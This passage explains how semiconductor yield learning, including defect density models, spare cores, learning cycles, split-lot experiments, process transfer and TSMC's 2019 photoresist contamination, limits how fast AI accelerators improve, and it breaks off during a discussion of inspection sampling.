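# How the speed of semiconductor yield learning limits AI hardware improvement

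## Yield, defect density and the learning cycle

Yield is the share of chips from a factory that work well enough to sell. When a manufacturer starts a new chip or manufacturing process, many of the first chips fail, and engineers spend months or years finding and removing the causes, which the industry calls yield learning. This matters for AI because the processors that train and run large AI models, known as AI accelerators, are among the largest chips anyone makes, and larger chips are more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. A company cannot sell a better accelerator in quantity until engineers have learned to make it. They can judge most changes only by making more chips, which takes months.

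### From wafer to working chip

Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A factory (a "fab") makes many copies of the same chip on each wafer, and each copy occupies a rectangle called a die. Machines build the circuit in layers. They deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, project a pattern onto the resist through a plate called a mask, etch away the exposed material, clean and polish the surface, then repeat for the next layer. They make the transistors first, then the metal wiring above them. ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2003), a chapter of the chip industry's shared planning roadmap, lists 516 steps and 29 mask levels for a leading process of its day and projects 716 steps and 39 levels for 2018. Wafers move through these steps in lots, usually of 25.

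After the last layer, a machine tests every die by touching fine needles to it. The good dies go on to packaging and further tests. Chips are lost at four points: wafers break or go through a step twice, dies fail the needle test, packaging damages good dies, and some chips fail during burn-in, when they are run hot to expose early failures. WikiChip's *Yield* gives the overall yield as the product of the yields at these four points. An accelerator's package also needs functioning memory stacks, which have their own yield problems. When engineers say only "yield", they usually mean die yield, the share of dies that pass the needle test.

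Dies fail that test for different reasons. Random defects occur by chance, as when a stray particle bridges two wires or a pinhole opens in an insulating film. Systematic defects recur because the process, or its interaction with the design, keeps producing them. Other dies have no broken circuits but run too slowly or draw too much power, which WikiChip calls parametric loss. A seller can sometimes sell such a die as a lower grade.

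Random defects decline only as the machines and the process get cleaner. Systematic defects leave a pattern that engineers can trace, so they usually make faster progress on them. In *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, Leachman (2014) described a survey of fabs at five companies in 2002 and 2003, in which the most common pattern was a ring of dead dies at the wafer's edge, where film thickness is hard to control.

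Leachman separated random from systematic losses by looking at the best-yielding positions on the wafer. In one set of 755 wafers, 43% of dies worked on average, but the die at the best position, well away from the edge and other low-yielding areas, worked on 57% of the wafers. Some of that higher yield was luck, so Leachman adjusted for it and concluded that yield would have been about 52% with only random defects and about 83% with only systematic ones. Multiplying the two gives the overall 43%. Systematic losses were larger in eight of eleven devices from the surveyed fabs, partly because Leachman counted a sudden burst of particles (an "excursion") as systematic, on the ground that it has a beginning and a source.

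### Defect density and die size

The usual formula for random losses starts from the defect density, D0, which is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. A die of area A collects A·D0 defects on average. If defects fall independently of one another, the number on any one die follows the Poisson distribution, and the chance that a die has none is its yield:

Y = exp(−A·D0)

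Because die area is in the exponent of the yield formula, a large die has a much lower yield than a small one made on the same production line. A phone processor measures about 1 cm². Nvidia's H100 accelerator measures 814 mm², or just over 8 cm² (NVIDIA, 2022). The later B200 package holds about 1,600 mm² of silicon in two dies, according to the chipmaker Cerebras's 2026 share prospectus, so each die is about 8 cm².

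| D0 (defects per cm²) | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

At 0.5 defects per cm², a process could already yield enough phone chips to sell but would be hopeless for a large accelerator without some form of repair. Cutting D0 from 0.1 to 0.05 also helps the larger die far more, raising the accelerator's output by 49% and the phone chip's by 5%. Nobody can judge a process from a yield percentage without knowing the die area, since the 61% and 2% in the first row are for the same process.

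The Poisson formula remains in daily use because it lets engineers analyse each layer separately. Defect densities from different layers add up, so their yields multiply, and an engineer can calculate the gain from a cleaner third metal layer without modelling the rest of the chip. The formula also allows a fab to measure D0 from one product. Leachman described a method that treats neighbouring dies as a pair and counts the pair as working only if both dies do. The pair then behaves like a single die of twice the area, and larger groups give yields for larger areas. On a plot of the logarithm of yield against area, the slope of the line gives D0, and its height at zero area gives the yield left by losses that do not depend on area. The split is imperfect because edge losses grow with die size, so some of them are counted in D0.

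Real defects cluster around particles from a machine, around excursions and at wafer edges, as IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* explains. The Poisson formula, which assumes that defects fall independently, therefore underestimates yield, because a second defect on a die that has already failed does no further harm. A drawing in UMBC's course notes, *Design Verification & Testing*, shows a wafer of 22 chips on which scattered defects leave 12 good chips and clustered defects leave 17. Suppose half of a wafer has no defects and the other half has 0.2 per cm², for an average of 0.1. Dies of 8 cm² would yield 100% on the clean half and 20% on the other, or 60% overall, whereas the Poisson formula with the average density gives 45%.

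The negative binomial model handles this by letting the local defect density vary from place to place according to a gamma distribution, a flexible bell-like or steeply falling curve, and averaging the Poisson yield over it. The result is

Y = (1 + A·D0/α)^(−α)

where α, the cluster parameter, is small when defects bunch tightly. As α grows the formula turns back into Poisson's, and Leachman treated the two as the same from about 10 upwards. Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev, in *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture*, put the typical range at 0.3 to 7. The 2003 roadmap used 2, having tried 5 in an earlier edition, because 2 fitted most fabs better.

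With α at 2, the 8 cm² die yields 11% instead of 2% at a D0 of 0.5, and 51% instead of 45% at 0.1. For the 1 cm² die at 0.1, the correction is less than one percentage point. So clustering matters most for a big die early in the life of a process, and new accelerators are often such dies. In *Yield Prediction for Integrated Circuits Manufacturing Through Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, a Poisson model also consistently underestimated the true yield on factory wafer maps from an industrial partner.

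Defect clustering also affects the reliability of chips that pass testing. *Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* used data on 77,000 IBM microprocessors to show that good dies with many faulty neighbours on the wafer failed early more often than good dies with few or none.

The negative binomial model is better but requires a value for α, which a fab can estimate from its own defect counts and an outsider usually cannot. Suppose a press report puts the yield of an 8 cm² die at 20%. The Poisson formula implies a D0 of 0.20, while the negative binomial with α at 2 implies 0.31, about 50% higher. Leachman considered Poisson accurate enough for small dies, or where a die collects fewer than one defect on average. Engineers still use it. *YAP+ (2025)* applies it to the particles that spoil the bond when two dies are joined face to face.

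### Selling chips with faulty parts

Both formulas assume that one defect ruins a die, which is mostly untrue for accelerators. An accelerator consists largely of many copies of one small processor, called a core, and if a core fails, the maker can switch it off and sell the chip with the rest. Memory makers have long relied on the same idea. In the 2003 roadmap, the defect budget for DRAM, the standard computer memory, covered only the 37% of the chip that had no spare parts, on the assumption that spares would replace defective parts elsewhere.

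If 80% of an 8 cm² die is repairable, a defect is fatal only in the other 1.6 cm², so only that area goes into the Poisson formula. At a D0 of 0.1, yield rises from 45% to 85%. A wafer holds 72 complete dies of the H100's size, so the number of saleable dies rises from about 32 to about 61. At a D0 of 0.5, the gain is larger, from 2% to 45%. An unrepairable die has that same 45% yield at a D0 of 0.1, so the spare cores raise yield as much as a fivefold cut in defect density would.

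Each H100 die has 144 cores, and Nvidia enables 132 of them in the main version and 114 in a version for standard server slots. Both versions use only 50 of the die's 60 megabytes of shared cache and 10 of its 12 memory controllers. *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025), published by Nvidia's rival Cerebras, attributes the unused cores to yield, because Nvidia can still sell a die with up to 12 faulty cores as the main version.

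It is uncertain how much of such a die can be repaired. Cerebras estimated that caches, memory controllers and internal wiring may take up to half the area of a chip like this, although designers can build some defect tolerance into those parts. If only half the die were repairable, yield at a defect density of 0.1 would be 67%, well short of 85%.

At 0.1 defects per cm², an H100 die has about 0.8 defects on average, but Nvidia switches off 12 of the 144 cores in the main version, more than random defects at that density require. The margin presumably also covers the early months of production, when defects are more common, as well as clusters and cores that work but run too slowly or too hot. Every H100 of the main version ships with 8% of its cores off, even if all 144 work, so redundancy reduces yield loss by giving up some performance.

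Cerebras has taken the approach to its limit by making one square chip of 46,225 mm² from a whole wafer. It used a reported defect density of 0.001 per mm² (0.1 per cm²) for the 5-nanometre process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips and Nvidia's. The figure does not come from TSMC. At that density, each chip would have about 46 defects on average, and by the Poisson formula the chance of a defect-free chip is around one in 10²⁰. The chip therefore has 970,000 tiny cores, of which 900,000 are active, and wiring that can route signals around defective cores.

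The smaller a chip's cores, the less silicon each defect disables. In Cerebras's comparison, a defect disables about 0.05 mm² of its own chip and about 6 mm² of an H100. The 59 defects expected on a wafer of H100-sized dies would therefore disable 361 mm² of silicon, while the 46 expected on Cerebras's wafer would disable about 2 mm². Cerebras sells one of the chips being compared, and its calculation treats all of the area as cores. The company also conceded that a cluster of defects could disable more cores than the spares can replace, which would disable the whole chip.

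The gap between 46 expected defects and 70,000 inactive cores is even wider than the H100's, so most of the inactive cores must be there for something other than replacing cores hit by random defects at that density. The company's first wafer-sized chip had far fewer spares, about 1 to 1.5% of its cores according to WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*, each able to replace a faulty neighbour. The current version, the WSE-3 Turbo, still has the same area and number of active cores (900,000) as the WSE-3, according to Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*.

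Software can take over some of this work. Cerebras uses its spares to give programs a complete grid of cores, whereas *TEMP (2025)* proposes leaving gaps in the grid and dividing the calculation among the working cores. With a quarter of the cores faulty, that system kept nearly 80% of its peak throughput. It tolerated broken links between cores less well, and its performance collapsed once 35% of the links had failed.

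### The learning cycle

Redundancy makes a poor process usable, but engineers still have to reduce the defect density. They do this in learning cycles with four stages: making wafers in the fab, testing the dies, diagnosing why some failed, and correcting the process. They then see whether the correction worked.

Fabrication is the longest part of the learning cycle. Wafers go through hundreds of steps, with a lot of waiting in between, and Krueger (2011) estimated that this takes "a number of months". Testing the finished wafers takes much less time.

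Leachman's survey described how fabs diagnose yield loss. Engineers first plot the failed dies on a map of the wafer and look for rings, stripes or repeated gaps. They lay the map over pictures from inspections made during production to learn which visible flaws kill a die. Then they check what the bad wafers had in common, such as a machine, a recipe or an unusually long wait between two steps. They also take some dies apart in a laboratory to find the physical fault. The better fabs kept a running account of their findings. In one example, engineers could explain 44 percentage points of lost yield, including 7 from bursts of particles that they had traced to specific machines and 6 from the wafer's edge.

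The method detects some causes of yield loss more easily than others. "We work on the problems that we can see", one fab said in the survey. Inspection reveals particles but often misses a slight mismatch between the design and the process, and Leachman thought that some fabs underrated systematic losses for this reason.

Engineers may correct the problem by cleaning a machine, adjusting a recipe or, when the printed pattern is at fault, ordering a new mask. They then have to run more wafers to find out whether the correction worked, which starts the next cycle.

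Suppose wafers spend 12 weeks in the fab, and testing, diagnosis and correction take another 4. Each learning cycle then lasts 16 weeks, which allows only 3.25 cycles a year. Halving the 4 weeks of work after the fab would raise the rate to 3.7 cycles a year, while cutting the fab time by a third, to 8 weeks, would raise it to 4.3.

A team that removes half of the remaining defects in every cycle needs three cycles, or 48 weeks, to bring D0 from 0.5 down to 0.1. A team that removes 30% needs five, or 80 weeks. In both cases, the yield of the repairable accelerator die rises from 45% to about 85%. How much engineers learn in each cycle therefore matters as much as the number of cycles.

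The 2003 ITRS roadmap made a similar calculation for the whole industry, assuming 1.5 days in the fab for each mask level. At 29 levels that came to 43.5 days, or 8.4 cycles a year, and at the 35 levels expected by 2008 it came to 52.5 days, or 7.0 cycles. These were planning figures that counted only the time in the fab. The roadmap also assumed that four new sources of defects would appear each year and that each would take one more fab trip to find and fix, which reduced the useful cycles to 4.4 a year in 2003 and 3.0 in 2008. Raising yield from 30% to 80% within a year would then require a gain of about 11 percentage points per cycle in 2003 and 17 in 2008. This assumption about diagnosis is much more pessimistic than the 4 weeks above. If finding and fixing a fault takes as long as a 12-week fab trip, there is time for only two cycles a year.

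Fabs learn faster than these calculations imply because learning cycles can overlap. A fab starts new wafers all the time and has wafer lots at every stage of the process, so engineers can start an experiment before the previous one finishes, and separate teams can pursue separate faults on different lots. Engineers can also apply a correction to a late step to wafers that have not yet reached it. If the fault lies in the upper wiring, for example, a lot already ten weeks into processing can receive the new recipe and finish two weeks later. Some evidence is also available before a lot is finished. Inspection between steps catches visible flaws within days, fabs usually run an electrical test just after the first metal layer, and engineers can send wafers through only the few steps they want to study.

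Overlap helps most when faults are independent, and often they are not. Leachman found that large losses hide smaller ones, and that transistor faults tend to dominate early in a process's life and obscure wiring faults present from the start. Engineers cannot start on a hidden fault until they have fixed the one obscuring it, however many lots are in the fab.

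## Split-lot experiments: what studies of 1990s factories measured

Yield varies even when nobody changes the process, so a few better wafers do not prove that a correction worked. Engineers usually test a correction with a split-lot experiment. Suppose they suspect that an etching step stops too early and leaves some of the holes between wiring layers blocked. They halt a lot of 25 wafers just before that step, then give twelve wafers the usual etching time and another twelve a longer one. The two groups then go through the rest of the normal process together. Weeks later, after the needle test, the engineers compare the groups' average yields.

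It would be simpler to make one lot the old way and the next lot the new way, but lots differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the change. One may reach a machine just after cleaning and another just before. A wafer's yield is roughly a sum of four parts:

yield = process average + lot effect + effect of the change + the wafer's own variation

Both halves of a split lot have the same lot effect, so it cancels when engineers subtract one half's average from the other's. Suppose lot effects have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and wafers within a lot have a standard deviation of 10. If engineers compare two whole lots of 25 wafers, chance alone gives the difference between the averages a standard deviation of 7.6 points. If they split one lot into two groups of 12, the standard deviation is 4.1 points, with about half as many wafers.

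Splitting does nothing about the variation between wafers in the same lot. Engineers can only average that out, and the number of wafers they need in each group is about

n ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between wafers and δ is the gain they want to detect. z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm (1.96 for the usual 5% significance level), and z₂ sets the power, the chance of catching a real gain (0.84 for 80%). With σ at 10 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 63 wafers per group, or six split lots. A 2-point gain takes about 390 per group, or 33 lots. With a single lot, they can reliably detect only gains of about 11 points or more. Because σ is squared, halving the variation between wafers cuts the number of wafers needed by three-quarters.

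### How much wafers varied in five plants

Chipmakers closely guard their yield data, and few outsiders have been able to put real numbers into that formula. For *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bohn (1995) obtained the number of working dies on every wafer in about 120 lots from five high-volume plants. The paper reports the variation but disguises the yields themselves. Four of the plants belonged to one American company, and the fifth was a foreign subcontractor.

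Bohn found that the standard deviation of yield within a lot ranged from 9% to 39% of the average yield. If the average yield is 50%, the 10 points assumed above are 20% of it, which is near the middle of that range. Factory managers told Bohn that most improvements after a product's first year raised yield by only 0.5 to 3%.

Bohn simulated split-lot experiments on the real data to find out how often noise would hide such improvements. In each trial, a computer randomly drew 12 wafers from a lot to represent the old method and 12 to represent the new one, and the same wafer could be drawn more than once. All the wafers had received the same treatment, so any difference between the groups was noise. After more than a thousand trials for each plant, Bohn could calculate how often noise would outweigh a true gain of any given size. Bohn assumed a lenient rule, under which an engineer would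 adopt the new method if its wafers did better by any amount. For comparison, deciding by coin toss would miss 50% of real improvements.

| Plant and time since production began | Variation within a lot | Chance of missing a 1% gain | Chance of missing a 3% gain | Chance of missing a 10% gain | Lots needed to catch a 1% gain 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3.5 years | 9% | 38% | 19% | 3% | 41 |
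| G, start-up | 10% | 41% | 25% | 4% | 50 |
| A, 1.5 years | 20% | 46% | 36% | 12% | 148 |
| C, 3 years | 20% | 44% | 29% | 9% | 184 |
| C, 1 year | 32% | 47% | 40% | 20% | 444 |
| B, unknown | 39% | 47% | 41% | 23% | 630 |

The gains are relative, so a 3% gain takes yield from 50% to 51.5%. In every plant, a single split lot was only slightly better than a coin toss at detecting a 1% gain. A year and a half into production, Plant A would have needed 148 lots to be fairly sure of detecting a gain that small. That is seven weeks' output of a product running at 500 wafers a week. An engineer who also insisted on 5% significance would need about six times as many lots.

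The plants probably performed worse than these figures suggest. The engineer who supplied plant A's data picked lots in which few wafers had broken, and Bohn excluded one of that plant's periods, the noisiest of all, because of anomalies. Real experiments also go wrong in ways that ordinary production does not. One informant estimated that up to a third of lots needing special handling were processed incorrectly at some step.

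Plants A and G made the same product with the same process, but G had half as much variation at start-up as A had after 18 months, which suggests that much of the noise came from how people ran the plants. Plant A's variation then halved over two years. Plant C's fell, rose and fell again, while its yield rose slowly throughout. Noise was generally worst early on, when engineers had the most to learn. Bohn suggested that at that stage they should prioritize stabilizing the process over raising yield when the two conflict.

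Missed improvements lengthen a ramp. If noise hides three of every ten equally sized corrections, a team that would have halved the remaining defects in each 16-week cycle removes only 35%. It needs 64 weeks instead of 48 to bring D0 from 0.5 down to 0.1. In practice, the first faults in a new process often reduce yield by far more than 3% and are hard to miss, so noise probably slows learning most later in the ramp, when only small gains are left.

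Larger samples are an expensive remedy. Engineers can often do better by measuring something closer to the change than final yield, such as the width of the etched holes, or by running only the relevant steps (a short-loop experiment). Both methods require engineers to know already which measurement or steps matter. A third option is to search ordinary production records, which are also used for machine-learning diagnosis, for wafers that happened to get different treatment. Bohn and Lapré, in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, call this a natural experiment. It is cheap and allows very large samples, but two things that vary together may both depend on a third, and engineers cannot use past records to predict the effect of a machine the fab has never used. According to Bohn and Lapré, engineers may find a contamination problem this way but always confirm the cure with a controlled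 experiment before they return the machine to production.

The percentages in the table describe plants of around 1990, and yield may well vary less in a present-day fab, which has more automation and fewer manual adjustments. But even in a perfectly stable process, chance alone makes the yield of large chips vary from wafer to wafer. If a wafer holds 72 H100-sized dies, each with an 85% chance of being saleable, the standard deviation is 4.2 points. Detecting a 2-point gain then takes about 70 wafers per group, or six split lots. For a wafer with about 600 phone chips at the same yield, the standard deviation would be only 1.5 points, and one split lot would be enough. Clustered defects increase the variation in both cases. Engineers therefore have good reason to test process changes on small dies when they can, although a fault specific to the accelerator's design will show up only on the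 accelerator.

### Wafers to sell or wafers to learn from

Experiments use machine time that could otherwise make products for sale. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, modelled how a fab divides its capacity between the two while it is still bringing a process up to full output. In their model, deliberate experiments improve yield. Experiments cost more early in a product's life, when prices are high, but what engineers learn early also improves every later wafer. The model is a dynamic program, which finds the best split of capacity in each period while accounting for its effect on all later periods.

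Experimenting early sacrifices dies when prices are highest but leaves more time to benefit from better yield. Suppose a fab makes 1,000 wafers a month at 60% yield and expects to sell the product for two years. If it devotes a tenth of its capacity to experiments for the first three months, it gives up the equivalent of 180 fully good wafers. If early dies sell for twice the later price, that loss equals 360 wafers at the later price. Raising yield by 5 points then gains the equivalent of 50 wafers a month for the remaining 21 months, or 1,050. If the fab waits a year to start the same experiments, the loss falls to 180, but only nine months remain to benefit, so the gain falls to 450. Waiting would be better only if prices fell much more steeply or the improvement were much smaller.

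The example overstates the capacity lost to experiments, because half of each split lot is ordinary production and the fab can often sell the working dies from the other half too. It also assumes that the experiments succeed. At the error rates Bohn found, the fab would waste some of that capacity, which is another reason to reduce noise first.

Terwiesch and Bohn also considered fabs that make more defects when they run their machines faster, and managers who misunderstand where learning comes from. For example, a manager who thinks yield improves simply because the fab makes more wafers would be tempted to cut experiments to make more wafers.

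The conflict should be sharpest when a fab cannot meet demand. In *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, Bohn and Terwiesch used figures from hard disk manufacturing to show that yield is worth most when capacity is short, as in a ramp, because every extra good unit is an extra sale. The same should hold for an accelerator in short supply, with each wafer used for experiments costing more in lost sales and each point of yield gained bringing in more revenue.

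Fabs ration experiments by quota. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a development project allowed five normal lots and two "hot" lots a week. Hot lots go to the front of the queue at every machine, which roughly halves their time in the fab but delays everyone else's wafers. Even so, hot lots usually take more than a month.

A company must also decide how well its engineers should understand a process before it starts selling chips made with it. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) estimated the costs of starting late and of starting with poor yield for eight processes that made 4-megabit DRAM chips. To estimate the cost of lateness, they compared the price when the first such chips reached the market with the price when each process began production. Lateness cost the eight producers between $93 and $112 per chip in their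 first month. Poor yield, measured against the best of the eight at the time, cost seven of them less than $14 per chip in any month. The eighth started with such low yield that its cost reached $1,466 per chip in the second month.

So it paid to enter early with mediocre yield, but not with a process that hardly worked. This result depends on the collapse of DRAM prices in those years, and the maker of a chip that holds its price has less reason to rush. The calculation also leaves out the harm that a troubled new process does to other products in the same fab.

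### Engineers are scarce too

Economists have traditionally treated learning as a by-product of output. Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), for instance, found average learning rates of 20% for seven generations of DRAM. Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) examined whether volume was the cause. It used a University of California, Berkeley, survey of fabs and tracked the defect density of new processes from their first months in a factory. Appleyard and colleagues, who summarised an early version of the analysis, listed 36 such processes in 18 fabs.

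Defect densities fell faster where managers assigned more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving, so production volume alone did not explain the rate of improvement. The effect was strongest for defects caused by steps that strayed outside their tolerances. It was also very hard for fabs that began with a high defect density to catch up, especially with the finest features of the day. This fits Bohn's findings, since an unsteady process both lowers yield and makes it hard to see how to raise it.

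Moving engineers to a new process from older ones in the same fab slowed improvement in the older processes. A company that brings up a new node in a working factory may therefore lose some output of the chips it already sells, and a forecast that covers only the new node will omit this loss.

This evidence comes from comparing companies, not from an experiment, so a fab that puts many engineers on a problem may also be better managed in other ways. Large differences between companies remained even after the statistical analysis controlled for every measured factor. The management practices that mattered elsewhere also explained much less among makers of custom chips, many of which were foundries, making chips that other companies had designed. Those fabs changed their processes in small, frequent steps and seldom had a separate development factory. TSMC is also a foundry, but it now introduces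 the industry's most advanced processes, and in that respect it is more like the memory and processor makers of the 1990s than the foundries of that time. The general finding about engineering effort probably applies to TSMC, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

### What gets lost when a process moves

Companies often develop a process in one fab and manufacture with it in another, and Hatch and Mowery found that some of what the engineers had learned was lost in the move. This is partly because nobody writes it all down. Appleyard and colleagues found in interviews with companies that the recipe records the settings that worked, while the many experiments that failed may exist only in one engineer's notebook or memory. When a familiar fault appears in the new factory, engineers there may repeat experiments that others have already done. A volume fab may also run ten times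 as many wafers as the development fab, and its machines then need different calibration and maintenance.

Hatch and Mowery found that new processes started better when the company had a dedicated development fab, when that fab was near the factory, and when both used the same equipment. Appleyard and colleagues described, under invented names, two companies whose experiences illustrate why.

"Supreme Technologies" developed a memory process in which about 90% of the steps were new, compared with the usual 50 to 55%. Its development fab had at most one each of several critical machines, so experiments waited in queues, which lengthened each learning cycle. The project fell about a year behind. To recover some of the lost revenue, senior managers then told the development fab to make chips for sale, which probably delayed the remaining engineering work further. Less than six months before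 the transfer began, the company also switched the receiving factory to one that used wafers of a different diameter.

"Multiplex Electronics" developed each process in a fab large enough to begin commercial production, with up to seven times the weekly output of Supreme's development fab at the time of transfer. Engineers from the receiving factory worked at the development site for six months to a year and took home a binder that included a section on known patterns of failure. During the transfer, both fabs partly processed more than 200 test wafers to check that their results matched, and the company expected the new factory's yield to come within 1% of the old one's. It aimed for a defect density of 0.2 per cm² before releasing a process to volume production. That was good enough for the chips of the 1990s but would give an 8 cm² die without spare parts a yield of 20%.

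Intel took duplication furthest with a policy called "copy exactly", which it followed from about 1991. A new factory had to use the same machines and settings as the development fab, and engineers could not alter the recipe until yield and output were high. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) compared two Intel ramps. With the 1.0-micrometre process, the last before the policy, yield fell after the transfer to volume production. With the 0.5-micrometre process, yield continued along the development fab's curve. Two ramps several years apart differ in many ways, and the Intel Foundation helped pay for the study, but the result agrees with what Hatch and Mowery found across many companies.

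Copying also has drawbacks. Intel had to equip new factories with machines that were no longer the latest, and engineers there could not act on good ideas. To work out when copying is worthwhile, Terwiesch and Xu built a model in which knowledge of a process grows with engineering effort and shrinks whenever the recipe changes, because some of that knowledge no longer applies. More knowledge raises yield, with diminishing returns, while a better recipe lowers the cost of each wafer. In this model, a company does best to freeze the recipe at first, even if changing it costs nothing, when it understands the process poorly, learning is difficult, demand is rising steeply and the product will not sell for long.

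A new AI accelerator on a new node comes close to meeting all of these conditions. However, a strict freeze would also hold back recipe changes that could remove systematic defects. The model omits this benefit because it assumes that recipe changes lower cost, while yield rises only as engineers learn to carry out the existing recipe. If the recipe itself kills dies, copying it exactly reproduces the fault in every factory.

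## Inspection and run-to-run control: TSMC's 2019 photoresist incident and wafer polishing

A fab can repeat a proven recipe exactly and still ruin wafers, because machines wear and suppliers' materials occasionally vary. In January 2019, TSMC found lower yields than normal on wafers from its well-established 16- and 12-nanometre processes at Fab 14B in Tainan, southern Taiwan. The cause was a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating.

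TSMC (2019) said in a 15 February statement that abnormal treatment of one component had created a foreign polymer in the resist. The company detected the effect only later, when the wafers' yield became abnormal. It then scrapped more wafers than it had first estimated, to protect the quality of its deliveries.

TSMC expected the incident to cut its first-quarter revenue by about $550 million and to recover that revenue in the second quarter by making replacement wafers. It also brought some production forward and had extra demand, which together added about $230 million to the first quarter. In April its chief executive, C.C. Wei, put the net effect at about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue, according to Thomson Reuters' *Q1 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2019). The lasting cost was smaller, with a preliminary loss of NT$6.1 billion (about $200 million) in TSMC's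 *2018 Annual Report*, which the *2019 Annual Report* reduced to NT$3.4 billion (about $110 million).

The February statement does not give the number of wafers TSMC lost. Chang and Hsu's *Sub standard raw materials responsible for low yield rate* (2019), written for Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that more than 10,000 wafers were affected. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Fab 14 B Hit With Chemical Contamination* (2019) gave a range of 10,000 to 30,000 and named Nvidia among the fab's 14 customers.

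Both reports date from January, before TSMC decided to scrap more wafers, and their figures look low compared with the $550 million in lost revenue. If 30,000 wafers accounted for that loss, each would have sold for over $18,000, several times the usual price of a 16-nanometre wafer at the time. At an assumed price of $5,500, the loss would correspond to 100,000 wafers.

### Why late detection is expensive

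The number of wafers that an excursion can damage depends on how quickly the fab is working and how long the fault goes unnoticed:

wafers at risk = wafers processed per day × days before detection

Suppose a fab coats 1,000 wafers a day with contaminated resist at one layer, a third of the way through a 60-day process. Wccftech's *TSMC $550 Million Blunder Destroyed Thousands Of NVIDIA GPU Wafers* quoted a trade magazine's estimate of about 60 days for the 14- and 10-nanometre generations, so that length is roughly right for Fab 14B.

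| Where engineers notice the fault | Delay | Wafers at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection just after the layer | 1 day | 1,000 |
| Electrical test after the first metal layer | 10 days | 10,000 |
| Needle test of finished wafers | 40 days | 40,000 |

By the time the first bad wafers reach the needle test, the fab has processed another 40 days' worth with the same fault, or fewer if the batch of resist runs out first. TSMC's statement does not give the date Fab 14B started using the resist, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual delay.

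The number of wafers affected also depends on the source of the fault. If the fab in the example has 20 identical coating machines, a worn part in one affects 50 wafers a day, while a bad chemical supplied to all 20 affects 1,000. Longer processes raise the risk further. The same trade magazine expected a 7-nanometre process to take 80 to 85 days, so a fault a third of the way through could go unnoticed for about 55 days.

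Fab 14B's processes were mature, so TSMC mainly lost output. During a ramp, an excursion can also ruin experiments. Contaminated resist would affect both halves of a split lot, so engineers could still compare them if the damage was mild. If hardly any dies worked in either half, engineers would learn little and have to start again with fresh wafers, losing most of a learning cycle.

TSMC responded partly by trying to catch bad chemicals before they reached a wafer, when no wafers are yet at risk. In April 2019, Wei listed better in-house tests of incoming materials, tighter quality certification with all suppliers, and more monitoring on and off the production line. TSMC's *2019 Annual Report* adds that the company formed a task force on material quality, checked materials at critical points in production, and required suppliers to use statistical process control. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report*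 says that the following year the company opened a laboratory for advanced material analysis and began building a database of chemical "fingerprints" for raw materials.

A chemical fingerprint is useful because a fab does not know in advance which impurities will matter. The 2003 ITRS roadmap described the relation between impurity levels and yield as a fundamental challenge, and one of its aims was to establish whether ever stricter purity limits were necessary. A test for known contaminants can miss a new polymer, which engineers are more likely to detect by comparing a batch's whole chemical profile with those of earlier good batches. They must still decide which differences are harmless.

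### The main inspection and measurement tools

TSMC also promised stronger in-line inspection, which suggests that at least some of the damage was detectable before the wafers were finished. Fabs use inspection tools to find flaws and metrology tools to check dimensions. US export controls restrict which of these tools some Chinese fabs can buy.

Optical inspection is the usual way to search a whole wafer for defects. A machine scans the surface with laser or ultraviolet light and compares each die with its neighbours. The dies should be identical, so any difference may be a defect. This works well for stray particles but less well for a fault that changes every die in the same way, because neighbouring dies still match. To find such a fault, engineers need to compare the wafer with a known good one or with the design.

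Small defects are hard to detect with light because a particle much smaller than the wavelength scatters light in proportion to the sixth power of its diameter. A particle half as wide scatters only a sixty-fourth as much. An operator can compensate by scanning more slowly or by setting the machine to flag fainter signals, though flagging fainter signals causes more false alarms from harmless roughness. The ITRS roadmap assumed that a defect could be fatal if it was at least half as wide as the narrowest wires. This critical size was 54 nanometres in 2003 and 25 nanometres in 2009, and it is much smaller today.

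Electron-beam inspection has finer resolution because an electron beam can focus on a much smaller spot than light can, but it is slow. Imaging one layer of an 8 cm² accelerator die with pixels 10 nanometres wide requires 8 trillion pixels, which takes 22 hours at 100 million pixels a second. Fabs therefore use electron beams mainly on small areas where they expect defects, and toolmakers have built machines that use many beams in parallel.

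Three other measurements show whether a step has stayed within its limits:

- **Line width.** An electron microscope measures the width of selected printed lines, known as the critical dimension.
- **Film thickness and shape.** A machine shines light on a film or a regular grating of lines and records the reflected spectrum. Software then finds the thickness, height and slope that would best explain that spectrum. For gratings, engineers call this scatterometry.
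- **Layer alignment.** A machine compares marks in two successive layers to measure how far one has shifted from the other, known as the overlay error.

Early measurements can save the wafer itself. If engineers find that the resist pattern is too wide or misaligned, they can strip the resist and print the layer again, but only before etching, which makes the error permanent.

### How many wafers to sample

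Inspection takes time and expensive equipment, so fabs inspect only some wafers. The ITRS roadmap assumed they would inspect 10% of the wafers in a lot, or two or three out of 25. Inspection also carries a small risk of adding particles to the wafer. The roadmap's particle budget for 2003 allowed an inspection tool to add up to 355 particles per square metre on each pass, or about 25 on a 300 mm wafer.

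A sample of two is enough if a fault visibly affects every wafer. If it affects one wafer in ten at random, the chance of finding at least one bad wafer in a sample of m is

P = 1 − 0.9^m

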